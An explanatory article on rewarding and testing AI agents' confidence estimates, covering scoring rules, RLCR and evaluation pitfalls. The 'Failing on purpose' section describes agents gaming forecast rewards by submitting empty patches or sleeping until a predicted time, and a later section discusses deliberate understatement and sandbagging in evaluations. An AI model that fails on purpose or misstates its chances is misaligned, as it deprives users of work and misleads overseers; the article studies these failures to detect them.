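When an agent reports a 40% chance of success, the warning is useful only if that is its real estimate, which depends largely on what its developer rewarded during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The model learns to sound sure of itself if the score counts only successes, and to underpromise if the score penalizes confident failures too heavily.

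### Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student with a 10% chance of guessing right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by leaving a blank. Any chance of being right, however small, therefore makes guessing the higher-scoring choice on average. When the researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

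Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers this way, including SWE-bench. A model that expresses uncertainty will score lower on these benchmarks than an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) made the same case in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in Nature.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The engineer's threshold for handing over a bug is two thirds, so the penalty is 2 points. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − 2(1 − *p*) points on average, which is above zero only if *p* is above two thirds. The scoring matches the effect on her time, since a fix saves her one hour and a failure loses her two. Kalai and colleagues don't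 expect benchmarks to match every user's gains and losses, and they would accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds as long as the instructions state them.

A threshold still doesn't teach a model to give accurate percentages, because an agent with a 70% chance of success and one with a 95% chance should both answer if the threshold is below 70%. Right-or-wrong grading doesn't either, since a model that adds "99% sure" to every answer gets the same score as one that adds its real estimate.

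### Scoring the stated number

To reward accurate percentages, the developer has to score them. Let *c* be the stated confidence and *Y* the outcome, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The Brier reward is 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², which is one minus the Brier score for a single task, so higher is better. If the true chance of success is *p*, the average reward is

*p* × (1 − (1 − *c*)²) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *c*²) = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)²

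Only the last term depends on the model's estimate, and it disappears when *c* = *p*. A model with a 60% chance of success earns 0.76 on average if it estimates 60%, and 0.67 if it estimates either 30% or 90%. Underpromising and overclaiming by 30 points therefore lose the same amount. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

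Some formulas that look just as sensible don't have this property. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests a penalty equal to the plain gap between confidence and outcome, |*c* − *Y*|, to protect calibration when developers train models on human feedback. For a model with a 60% chance, the average gap is

0.6 × (1 − *c*) + 0.4 × *c* = 0.6 − 0.2*c*

which is smallest when *c* is 100%. With a 40% chance, the best report is 0%. Under this penalty alone, a model does best by claiming certainty about everything except a coin flip.

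### How a reward can build in underpromising

Suppose a developer decides that a confident failure is worse than a hesitant success, which is often true for users, and makes the squared error count *b* times as much when the agent fails. The average penalty is then

*p*(1 − *c*)² + *b*(1 − *p*)*c*²

To find the best report, set the derivative with respect to *c* to zero:

−2*p*(1 − *c*) + 2*b*(1 − *p*)*c* = 0, so *c* = *p* / (*p* + *b*(1 − *p*))

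If failures are weighted three times as heavily as successes (*b* = 3), a model that believes it has a 60% chance of success does best by reporting 0.6/(0.6 + 1.2), or about 33%. If successes are weighted more heavily, it does best by reporting more than 60%.

| Model's actual estimate | Best report if errors on failures count triple | Best report if errors on successes count triple |
|---|---|---|
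| 20% | 8% | 43% |
| 40% | 18% | 67% |
| 60% | 33% | 82% |
| 80% | 57% | 92% |
| 95% | 86% | 98% |

Nobody told this model to underpromise, and the developer may never notice that the reward encourages it. But the engineer now sees 57% for a bug the model has an 80% chance of fixing, so she doesn't hand it over. The developer tried to account for the harm of failure in the probability, but the engineer should weigh that harm when she decides whether to hand over the bug.

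The formula divides the odds of success by *b*. If *b* is 3, a 60% chance, or odds of 3 to 2, becomes odds of 1 to 2, or 33%. The tasks stay in the same order of likelihood, and a user who knows *b* can multiply the odds by it to recover the original estimate.

The mix of training examples can create the same kind of bias. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Ashutosh Hathidara recorded an agent in a simulated online shop, where only 7.2% of the recorded steps came from successful attempts. Hathidara left most of the failures out of the training data, which raised the share to 35%. This multiplies the odds of success in the training data by about seven, so even under a Brier reward, the best report for a step with a 10% chance of success would be about 44%. The change doesn't undermine the study's main result for these recordings, which concerns how well the agent ranks its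 steps, but a developer who wanted accurate percentages would have to correct for it.

### Rewarding success and honesty together

The Brier reward alone can't train a useful agent, because a model can earn the maximum by answering nothing and reporting a 0% chance of success. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) saw this happen in *Beyond Binary Rewards* when they trained a model on calibration only. Its accuracy fell to zero and its calibration was perfect.

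Their own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds a point for a correct answer:

reward = *Y* − (*c* − *Y*)²

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that each normally require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs for a third of the questions and both for another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. It had to write out its reasoning, answer, list what might be wrong with the answer, and then state its confidence.

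The RLCR model answered 62.1% of the test questions correctly, compared with 63.0% for a model rewarded only for correct answers. Its expected calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the other model. The other model gave nearly every answer a confidence of 90–100%, and its AUROC was 0.50, compared with 0.69 for the RLCR model.

The improvement only partly carried over to other subjects. On six other sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.40 before any training, 0.46 after training on correctness alone and 0.21 after RLCR. An average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy is still large, and the RLCR model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. On one of the six sets, the model trained only on correctness looked well calibrated only because the questions were easy, so it was right about 90% of the time and gave roughly 90% confidence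 to every answer.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, connect this reward to the exam with penalties. Suppose the model takes the exam at every threshold at once, and stating a confidence of 70% means answering at all thresholds below 70% and leaving the rest blank. A model with a 70% chance of being right maximizes its expected score by doing this. If the exam at threshold *t* has weight 2(1 − *t*), the points add up to the RLCR reward.

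If every threshold counts equally, a stated chance *c* earns a reward of *c* for a success and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) for a failure. The average reward is still highest when the model states its true chance, but overstating that chance lowers the reward more than understating it by the same amount. For a model with a 60% chance, saying 80% lowers the average reward by 0.077 points and saying 40% lowers it by 0.038. A developer who worries more about overconfidence can therefore use this reward to make the model's mistakes tend to be low, which should happen without encouraging it to state a false number.

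In tests with three small models, Tan and colleagues found that rewards closer to the cautious end generally made the models less overconfident. But the caution may also lead models to solve fewer problems. On one set of mathematics problems, a model trained with the equal-weight reward solved 33% of the easy problems, compared with 53% for a model rewarded only for correct answers.

### Failing on purpose

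A reward for accurate forecasts can end up rewarding failure, because an agent can always hand in an empty patch and correctly report a 0% chance of success. Similarly, an agent that finishes early can make its time forecast come true by sleeping until the predicted time has passed.

Suppose the developer gives one point for success plus *k* times the Brier reward. An agent that reports its true chance *p* earns on average

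*p* + *k*(1 − *p*(1 − *p*))

As the agent's chance of success *p* rises, its expected score changes at a rate of 1 − *k*(1 − 2*p*). This rate is lowest at *p* = 0, where it equals 1 − *k*, so *k* must be at most 1 for a better chance of success to always raise the expected score. With *k* = 2, certain failure scores 2 points, while an attempt with a 30% chance of success scores 1.88 on average and one with a 50% chance scores 2. An agent with less than an even chance would therefore score higher by failing on purpose.

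RLCR uses *k* = 1, the largest safe value. Some other proper scoring rules have no safe value. The logarithmic rule, for example, gives ln(*c*) after a success and ln(1 − *c*) after a failure. However large the fixed reward for success, the expected penalty outweighs it when the chance of success is small enough, unless the developer limits how extreme the stated confidence can be.

Damani and colleagues tested the logarithmic rule on a guessing game with five options, in which the model could also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. The model soon gave the invalid answer nearly every time, so it had perfect calibration and no correct guesses. The version with the Brier reward guessed right 34% of the time. When the researchers used the logarithmic rule on ordinary questions, the model still attempted answers and got 59.5% right, so a faulty reward doesn't always lead to this behaviour.

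In July 2026, Tan and colleagues showed that it can also happen on ordinary questions. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with *k* = 2 on questions with paragraphs removed, as in the RLCR experiment.

| Difficulty | Correct, rewarded only for success | Correct, with *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 63% | 53% |
| Medium | 43% | 23% |
| Hard | 21% | 10% |

The model lost the largest share of its correct answers on the hard questions, where giving up is most advantageous under the formula. Under faulty rewards like this one, it sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With *k* = 2, its accuracy fell to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but barely changed on another.

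This is direct evidence that training can make a model abstain too much. But the model was small and the researchers knew the reward was faulty, so this doesn't show that released assistants have the same problem. An agent that had learned this habit would return the engineer's hard bugs unsolved and estimate its chance of success at 0%. A developer who checked only its calibration would think it was honest, because its estimates would be accurate.

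### Training an agent over a whole task

RLCR scores one answer at a time, but a coding agent takes dozens of steps before anyone knows whether it has succeeded. Hathidara extended the idea to longer tasks, mostly with a 7-billion-parameter agent doing household chores in a text simulation called ALFWorld. At every step, the agent chooses an action and rates the whole attempt's chance of success from 0 to 100.

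In each of 120 rounds of training, the agent tries four chores six times each. When an attempt ends, its success or failure becomes the label for every step in it. If the attempt fails, a step where the agent said 80% earns 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, and a step where it said 20% earns 0.96. There is also a small reward for writing the number in the right format. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each step with the average for the six attempts at that chore:

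advantage = (*Y* − group's success rate) + (step's reward − group's average step reward)

Behaviour with a positive advantage becomes more likely. Hathidara uses the final outcome because there are many good ways to do a chore, so marking a single step as right or wrong makes little sense.

Hathidara first tested the reward on recordings, where the agent learned to judge past attempts without acting on its own choices. The AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 on the chores, from 0.58 to 0.72 in text adventure games and from 0.46 to 0.85 in the online shop. Some of the gain came from noticing how far along an attempt was, but part of it remained in all three settings after Hathidara corrected for that. In the shop, six scoring formulas, including the plain gap |*c* − *Y*|, gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88. AUROC measures only how well the estimates are ordered, so this doesn't show that the plain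 gap produces accurate percentages.

When the agent then trained on its own live attempts at the chores, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Its success rate stayed at about 20%. Training it only to write its confidence in the right format didn't reduce the error.

Most of that improvement seems to come from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Only 5.7% of the steps belonged to successful attempts, but before training the agent's confidence averaged 47.5%. An agent that gave an estimate of 5.7% at every step would get a Brier score of 0.057 × 0.943, or about 0.054. The trained versions scored between 0.044 and 0.054, so the worst did no better. In the first three steps, where the estimates matter most for deciding whether to continue, the trained versions did slightly better than a constant estimate, and their AUROC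 rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

The agent got better at recognising which chores it would fail, but not at telling which of several attempts at the same chore would succeed. For those comparisons, its AUROC in the first three steps was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no reliable gain for any version. In the text adventure games it improved early on, but the gain disappeared over the full attempt. An agent trained this way might help the engineer choose which bugs to hand over, but it would help her little in deciding whether to stop a particular run.

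### Two additions that move the best answer

Hathidara added other terms to the Brier reward, and these change which number the agent should report. One of them, 0.1 × 4*c*(1 − *c*), is largest at 50% and is there to stop the agent from saying only 0% or 100%. With this term, the agent does best by maximising

−(*c* − *p*)² + 0.4*c*(1 − *c*)

Setting the derivative to zero gives *c* = (*p* + 0.2)/1.4, so an agent should report exactly what it believes only when it has a 50% chance of success. It should say 14% when it is certain to fail and 86% when it is certain to succeed.

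This agent fails most of the time, so the term pushes its estimates up. At an average chance of success of 5.7%, the formula gives an average report of about 18%, close to the 16% that the trained agent reported on average. When Hathidara replaced the term with one that rewards differences from the group's average confidence, the average report fell to 8.5% and the calibration error fell from 0.115 to 0.054. So roughly half of the remaining error probably came from the reward itself rather than from a failure to learn.

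The replacement unintentionally made the agent too pessimistic at the start of its attempts. In the first three steps, the agent reported an average 11% chance of success, but about 19% of its attempts succeeded.

Another version of the reward balances successes and failures, so that both count equally within each group of six attempts. If two of the six succeed, each success gets a weight of 1.5 and each failure a weight of 0.75. In general, a failure counts *b* = *p*/(1 − *p*) times as much as a success, where *p* is the group's success rate. Putting this into the earlier formula gives

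*c* = *p* / (*p* + *p*) = 50%

If training balances successes and failures within each group of attempts, an agent that can't tell its attempts apart should say 50% for any group with both outcomes, whether it succeeds in one of six attempts or five. The balancing removes information about the agent's actual success rate, which a calibrated estimate needs.

In the experiment, however, the agent trained with the balanced reward gave an average estimate of 16%, not 50%. Two features of the training probably lowered its estimates. When all six attempts at a chore failed, there were no successes to balance them, so low estimates earned the most reward. Failed attempts also ran about four times as long as successful ones, so they supplied many more steps. This agent was fairly well calibrated, but partly by luck. A developer who used the same reward on tasks of equal length might get estimates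 much closer to 50%.

### Prompts, second models and track records

Changing the reward means retraining the model, which most companies that build on someone else's model can't do. They can instead correct the model's estimates afterwards, show it its past results, or prompt it to consider its uncertainty.

Damani and colleagues compared several of these options on the same questions. The classifier in the table is a second model of the same size that reads each question and answer and estimates the chance that the answer is right.

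| Method | Calibration error, questions like those in training | Calibration error, six other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on correctness | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Same model, told to analyse its doubts | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Same model, with a separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| RLCR, without the written analysis | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Prompting helped only a little. Writing out the doubts also improved the RLCR model, but that model was already far better calibrated without it, so most of the benefit came from the reward.

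The classifier was nearly as well calibrated as RLCR. It ranked answers better than RLCR on mathematics (AUROC 0.78 vs. 0.67) but worse on the six other sets of questions (0.58 vs. 0.68). A classifier leaves the assistant unchanged, so it can't reduce the assistant's success rate, but it requires training and running a second large model. A smaller classifier that uses only the model's internal state takes less compute but performed worse, with a calibration error of 0.38 on those six sets.

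The simplest correction is a lookup table that replaces each stated percentage with the success rate of past tasks given the same percentage. It removes an average bias in either direction, but it can't distinguish between tasks that received the same number. The model trained only on correctness gave nearly everything 90–100%, so the table would change almost all of its estimates to about 63%. Like a fixed discount, the table would also need refitting for each new model.

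Rewarding "I don't know" during training teaches a model less than scoring its percentage estimates does. Damani and colleagues gave a model one point for a right answer, half a point for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. The model learned whether its chance of being right was above or below 50%, but not by how much. When they later asked it for percentages, its calibration error was 0.31, only slightly better than with no reward for abstaining.

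Showing a model its own record has worked poorly so far. In the nine-contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues, every model was still overconfident at the ninth contract, and some of the smaller ones had become worse at ranking the contracts. A handful of results in a prompt is far less feedback than the thousands of scored attempts in reinforcement learning. A company could instead give the record to a separate program, which could show the engineer that the agent has fixed six of the last ten bugs in the login service, regardless of the agent's own estimate.

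Barkan and colleagues warn that better self-prediction could also make AI agents more useful to people who want to misuse them.

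## How to test for overstatement and understatement

A developer's rewards and corrections can leave an agent's estimates of its own success too high or too low, so the developer has to test the estimates afterwards. The test requires only a set of tasks, the agent's estimates and the outcomes. But some common shortcuts make an agent that usually underestimates its success look accurate, and others hide whether the estimates are too high or too low.

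### Setting up the test

The developer should first decide what counts as success and tell the agent. "Fixed" could mean that the patch passes a set of tests, that the engineer accepts it, or that logins still work a week later. If the agent predicts one of these and the developer scores another, a good forecast can look inaccurate. In the nine-contract experiment, Barkan and colleagues told the models that a submission earned the dollar only if it passed every test case. The developer should also tell the agent how many attempts the estimate covers. An agent with a 50% chance on each of three independent attempts has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once.

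Next, the developer records the estimate in a separate session before the work starts. This keeps the agent from adjusting its work to fit the forecast, for instance by sleeping until the predicted time. The agent also shouldn't try out a solution while estimating, because it might base its estimate on a half-finished attempt, as Kaddour and colleagues point out.

The developer then runs each task several times, in fresh sessions so that the agent can't learn from earlier runs. Suppose the agent estimated a 70% chance of fixing a bug and fixed it in four of ten runs. Its Brier score is 0.33, of which 0.09 comes from the error in the estimate and 0.24 from variation between runs. With only one run, the developer can't separate the two. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses repeated runs in its measures for a similar reason.

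After ten runs on a single bug, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. If the developer can do only 100 runs and wants to measure the average error, 100 different tasks are better than ten tasks run ten times each, because a set of ten might be unusual. Even with 100 tasks, the measured success rate of an agent that fixes about half of them could be off by ten points either way, so the developer could easily miss that an agent understates its chances by five points. Halving the uncertainty takes about 400 tasks.

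### Why the test needs easy and hard tasks

Suppose one agent reports a 30% chance of fixing each bug and another reports 80%. A developer tests both on a hard set, where each fixes 25% of the bugs, and on an easy set, where each fixes 85%. The signed error is the average estimate minus the success rate.

| Test set | Signed error, always 30% | Brier score, always 30% | Signed error, always 80% | Brier score, always 80% |
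|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bugs | +5 points | 0.19 | +55 points | 0.49 |
| Easy bugs | −55 points | 0.43 | −5 points | 0.13 |
| Half of each | −25 points | 0.31 | +25 points | 0.31 |

The low forecaster looks almost perfectly calibrated on the hard bugs, but only because its usual estimate happens to be close to the success rate. The easy bugs show that it habitually guesses too low. This matters for the existing evidence because the agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested succeeded on only 22–35% of the tasks, so an agent that was pessimistic about everything would have looked well calibrated.

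Hard tasks can also make a fixed discount look smaller than it is. An agent that subtracts 30 points from its estimates can't report less than 0%, so its estimates are only 10 points too low on bugs it has a 10% chance of fixing, but 30 points too low on bugs it has an 80% chance of fixing.

A mixed set solves this only if the developer also reports results for each difficulty level. An agent that estimates a 55% chance of success on each bug has a signed error of zero on the combined set above, although its estimates are 30 points too high on the hard bugs and 30 points too low on the easy ones.

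The developer should sort the tasks by difficulty using other models' success rates or an earlier batch of runs, not the outcomes of the test runs. Suppose a perfectly calibrated agent estimates a 60% chance of fixing each of ten bugs and fixes six. Labeling the four failures "hard" afterwards would make the agent's estimates look 60 points too high on the hard bugs and 40 points too low on the easy ones.

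### Why the sign of the error matters

In the last row of the table, the two agents have the same Brier score, although one is too pessimistic and the other too optimistic. Expected calibration error also doesn't distinguish overstatement from understatement. Kaddour and colleagues collected mid-task estimates from Claude Opus 4.5 that were 10 points too high on average halfway through its runs, with a calibration error of 0.19. By the three-quarter mark, the estimates were 10 points too low, with a calibration error of 0.21. A developer who watched only the calibration error would have thought that almost nothing had changed, but a discount that improved the estimates at the halfway point would have made them worse at the three-quarter mark.

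Together, the two measures show whether a model's bands of estimates all err in the same direction. If they do, the calibration error equals the absolute value of the signed error, and if they don't, it is larger. Before starting work, GPT-5.2-Codex had a signed error of +0.35 and a calibration error of 0.35, so practically all of its bands were too high. At the halfway point, Claude's figures were +0.10 and 0.19, so some of its bands were too high and others too low, and no single discount would correct them all.

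Part of that 0.19 calibration error may be due to chance. If a developer sorts 100 tasks into ten bands of ten, even a perfectly calibrated agent will typically show an error of about 0.1, because the success rate in each small band varies by luck.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* bases its calibration score on the calibration error, so the score also ignores the sign. Its formula for AUROC gives no credit for ties. By that formula, the frank agent in the ten-bug example would score 12/24, or 0.50, instead of 0.71, and the agent that always estimates 60% would score 0 instead of 0.5. Models often repeat the same few round numbers, so counting each tie as half is safer.

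### Scoring time estimates

For time estimates, the counterpart of the signed error is the average bias that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko report. It is the geometric mean of forecast duration divided by actual duration, so a value above 1 means that forecasts are too long on average.

The ratio of forecast to actual time can't show whether a long forecast is a mistake or a cautious quantile, so the developer should explicitly ask the agent for both its median and its 90% quantile, then count how many jobs finish within each. If only 60% of jobs finish within the 90% quantile, the agent's times are too short. If all the jobs do, the times may be too long, but the strength of that evidence depends on the number of jobs. An agent with accurate 90% quantiles would finish 20 out of 20 independent jobs within them about 12% of the time, and 40 out of 40 only about 1.5% of the time.

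An agent could get exactly the right share without knowing anything about how long jobs take, by estimating ten hours for nine jobs and zero minutes for the tenth. To catch this, the developer can score each 90% quantile with the penalties from the login notice, nine units for each late minute and one for each early minute. On the ten past login jobs, an agent that always says 25 minutes averages a penalty of about 25 units. An agent that says ten hours nine times and zero once averages about 530, even if it gives the zero to the shortest job.

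Some practical details can distort the results:

- If the developer stops a job after two hours, it has no finishing time. Recording it as a two-hour job makes forecasts look longer than they really are, compared with the work.
- If the provider starts running the model twice as fast after the agent has given its forecast, a good forecast will look twice too long. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko list serving speed among the limits of their own results.
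- An agent that gives up after six minutes hasn't shown that a 15-minute forecast for a working fix was too long, so the developer should also report the ratios for successful runs alone.

### Lower estimates or better ones

A developer who makes an agent less confident needs to know whether it has learned anything about its tasks or just gives lower numbers. Kaddour and colleagues check this by comparing how far the estimates fall on working patches with how far they fall on broken ones. The table shows the effect of their bug-finding prompt on all three models.

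| Model | Fall on working patches | Fall on broken patches | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

With the prompt, overconfidence fell by about 12 to 15 points in all three models, but only Gemini and Claude became better at telling good patches from bad ones. The signed error alone doesn't show this difference. One of the patches that failed was a neat one-line change. An ordinary review gave it an 85% chance of success, while the bug-finding review gave it 25% because another part of the program would still leave out the new field.

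The differences for Gemini and Claude weren't statistically significant. If the prompt had added no information, gaps that large would turn up by chance about 18% of the time for Gemini and 9% for Claude.

When a prompt only shifts the estimates, the developer can get the same benefit more cheaply by recalibrating them. Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits a curve to past estimates and outcomes:

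log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *c* is the stated chance and *p* is the corrected one. The developer chooses *a* and *b* so that the corrected chances fit the outcomes as well as possible. For GPT's ordinary reviews, this correction cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, while the bug-finding prompt reduced it only to 0.30. The prompt also raised the price of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

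A calibration error of 0.01 is less impressive than it sounds. GPT's estimates barely separated good patches from bad ones, so the curve probably moved most of the estimates close to GPT's 35% success rate. The developer should also fit the curve on one set of tasks and test it on another, since it will nearly always look good on the tasks it was fitted to.

### What a pooled score mixes together

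When an agent gives an estimate at every step, the simplest way to measure discrimination is to pool all the steps and compute one AUROC. A high score may mean that the agent can tell easy tasks from hard ones, that its estimates follow how long the run has lasted, or that it can see this particular attempt is going well.

Suppose an agent attempts two bugs ten times each. It fixes the easy one nine times and the hard one once, and it always estimates its chance of success at 80% for the easy bug and 20% for the hard one. Pairing each of the ten successes with each of the ten failures gives 100 pairs. The success has the higher estimate in 81 pairs, the lower estimate in one, and the same estimate in 18, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90. But if the developer compares only attempts at the same bug, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.50.

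Run length can also inflate the score. Suppose successful attempts to fix a bug end after 10 steps and failed ones after 30. A predictor that only counts steps and scores later ones lower will rank the last 20 steps of every failed run below every step of the successful runs, which gives it a pooled AUROC of 0.83.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* separates these causes by restricting which steps the developer may compare. Hathidara first gives each task its average estimate to measure how well the agent ranks tasks, then compares attempts at the same task to remove the effect of difficulty, and finally compares those attempts only at the same step number to remove the effect of position as well. The table shows the results on the simulated household chores, before any calibration training, for two Qwen models with about 7 billion (7B) and 14 billion (14B) parameters.

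| What the developer compares | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| All steps pooled | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| All steps pooled, step counter only | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| First three steps pooled | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| First three steps pooled, step counter only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average estimate for each task, first three steps | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Attempts at the same task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Same task and same step number, all steps | 0.63 | 0.62 |

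Over all steps, a counter that uses no information about the chores outperforms both models. In the first three steps the counter is no better than chance, so the models' scores there reflect something other than the count. The larger model looks slightly better than the smaller one at that stage, but nearly all of its skill comes from distinguishing one chore from another. When Hathidara compared early attempts at the same chore, the larger model's estimates were no better than a coin flip. Over the whole run, both models' estimates gave a little information about how a particular attempt would end.

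Comparisons within a task are only possible when the agent sometimes solves the task and sometimes fails. Only 20 of the 128 chores met that condition for the smaller model and 22 for the larger one, so these figures are rough. A test set should therefore include tasks of medium difficulty as well as easy and hard ones. In six attempts, a task with a 50% success rate has a 97% chance of producing at least one success and one failure, but a task with a 5% success rate has only a 26% chance.

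### Signs of deliberate understatement

None of these scores can be used to distinguish deliberate understatement from a sincere underestimate. To look for a difference, the developer can vary something that shouldn't affect an honest estimate and see whether the number changes.

One option is to change who will read the estimate. The developer asks for one estimate to show a customer who is waiting for the fix, then another that only a scheduling program will read. The chance of success is the same, so if the estimate for the customer is consistently lower, the agent may be trying to avoid disappointing the customer.

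This comparison needs a control, because unrelated text can also change the answer. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that putting criticism, approval or irrelevant text before the question raised stated confidence across 30 publicly available models. Suppose that mentioning the customer lowers an estimate from 70% to 60%, but an irrelevant sentence of the same length lowers it to 62%. Then only two of the ten percentage points are specific to the customer.

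The wording of the question also matters. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) asked models for their confidence both as a percentage and as a category, after the same conversation. In 331 cases, the model answered "N/A" when asked for a percentage but did choose a category. A developer who saw only the "N/A" might think the model was being evasive, when it would have answered a different question. Before interpreting a gap between the estimates given to different audiences, the developer should check how much the estimate varies between neutral wordings.

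Another test is to raise the penalty for failure. An agent's honest estimate should stay the same unless the higher penalty would make it work more carefully, but the agent should become less willing to take the job. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models one point for a right answer, nothing for declining, and a penalty of between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. The models' stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty, so they showed no sign of lowering their estimates to avoid it. However, they also hardly declined more often as the penalty rose, although they should have.

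That makes it risky to infer a model's beliefs from its choices. With a penalty of 10, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 10/11, or about 91%. On a set of very hard exam questions with penalties of at least 10, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51%, yet it usually answered when its stated confidence was too low to justify answering. It got more than two-thirds of the questions wrong, so even 51% was too high. Its choices alone, though, would suggest that it had understated its confidence by 40 points or more.

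Bets can still be informative if the developer adds a comparison. Suppose an agent states a 50% chance of fixing a bug but accepts a contract that pays $1 for a fix and costs $3 for a failure. That contract is worth taking only if the chance is above 75%. Risk aversion, which Barkan and colleagues found in all the models they tested, can't explain the choice, because it would make the agent less likely to accept. But the agent might tend to accept any offer, so the developer should also offer the same terms on a coin flip. If the agent refuses the coin flip but accepts the bug contract, it is treating its chance of fixing the bug as higher than 50%.

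A developer can also test estimates without involving money. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) told models to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a given threshold, and varied the threshold. If an agent is told to decline any task below 70%, gives an estimate of 50%, and goes ahead anyway, its behavior contradicts its estimate.

An agent's stated confidence may be wrong even when it matches the agent's choices. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence, then asked them whether to give the answer to a user or say "I don't know". The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right. Experiments on the inner workings of two of the models suggested that the rating and the choice reflect the same internal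 readiness to commit. If training has made an agent too timid in both, its stated confidence will match its choices but still be too low.

With open models, the developer can compare the stated confidence with the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer, but that probability isn't a direct measure of the model's beliefs. Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.135 between stated confidence and this probability across individual questions. Models trained to follow instructions often assign nearly 100% to whichever option they choose, so a stated 80% could look like an understatement even if the model was wrong half the time.

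None of these comparisons can prove that an understatement is deliberate. A lower figure for customers shows that the audience affects the estimate, but the agent may only be imitating engineers who pad the dates they give customers. Finding no differences doesn't prove that the agent is frank either. An agent that takes 30 points off its estimate for every audience, and bets as if the lower number were true, would pass all of these tests. Barkan and colleagues also mention the concern that a model might deliberately underperform in an evaluation, which could make a low estimate look accurate.

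The clearest evidence of deliberate understatement may come from the company rather than the model. If the model gives an 80% chance of fixing a bug when the developer asks it directly, but the company's product shows the customer 50%, the developer can read the product's instructions and code to find out what lowered the estimate.
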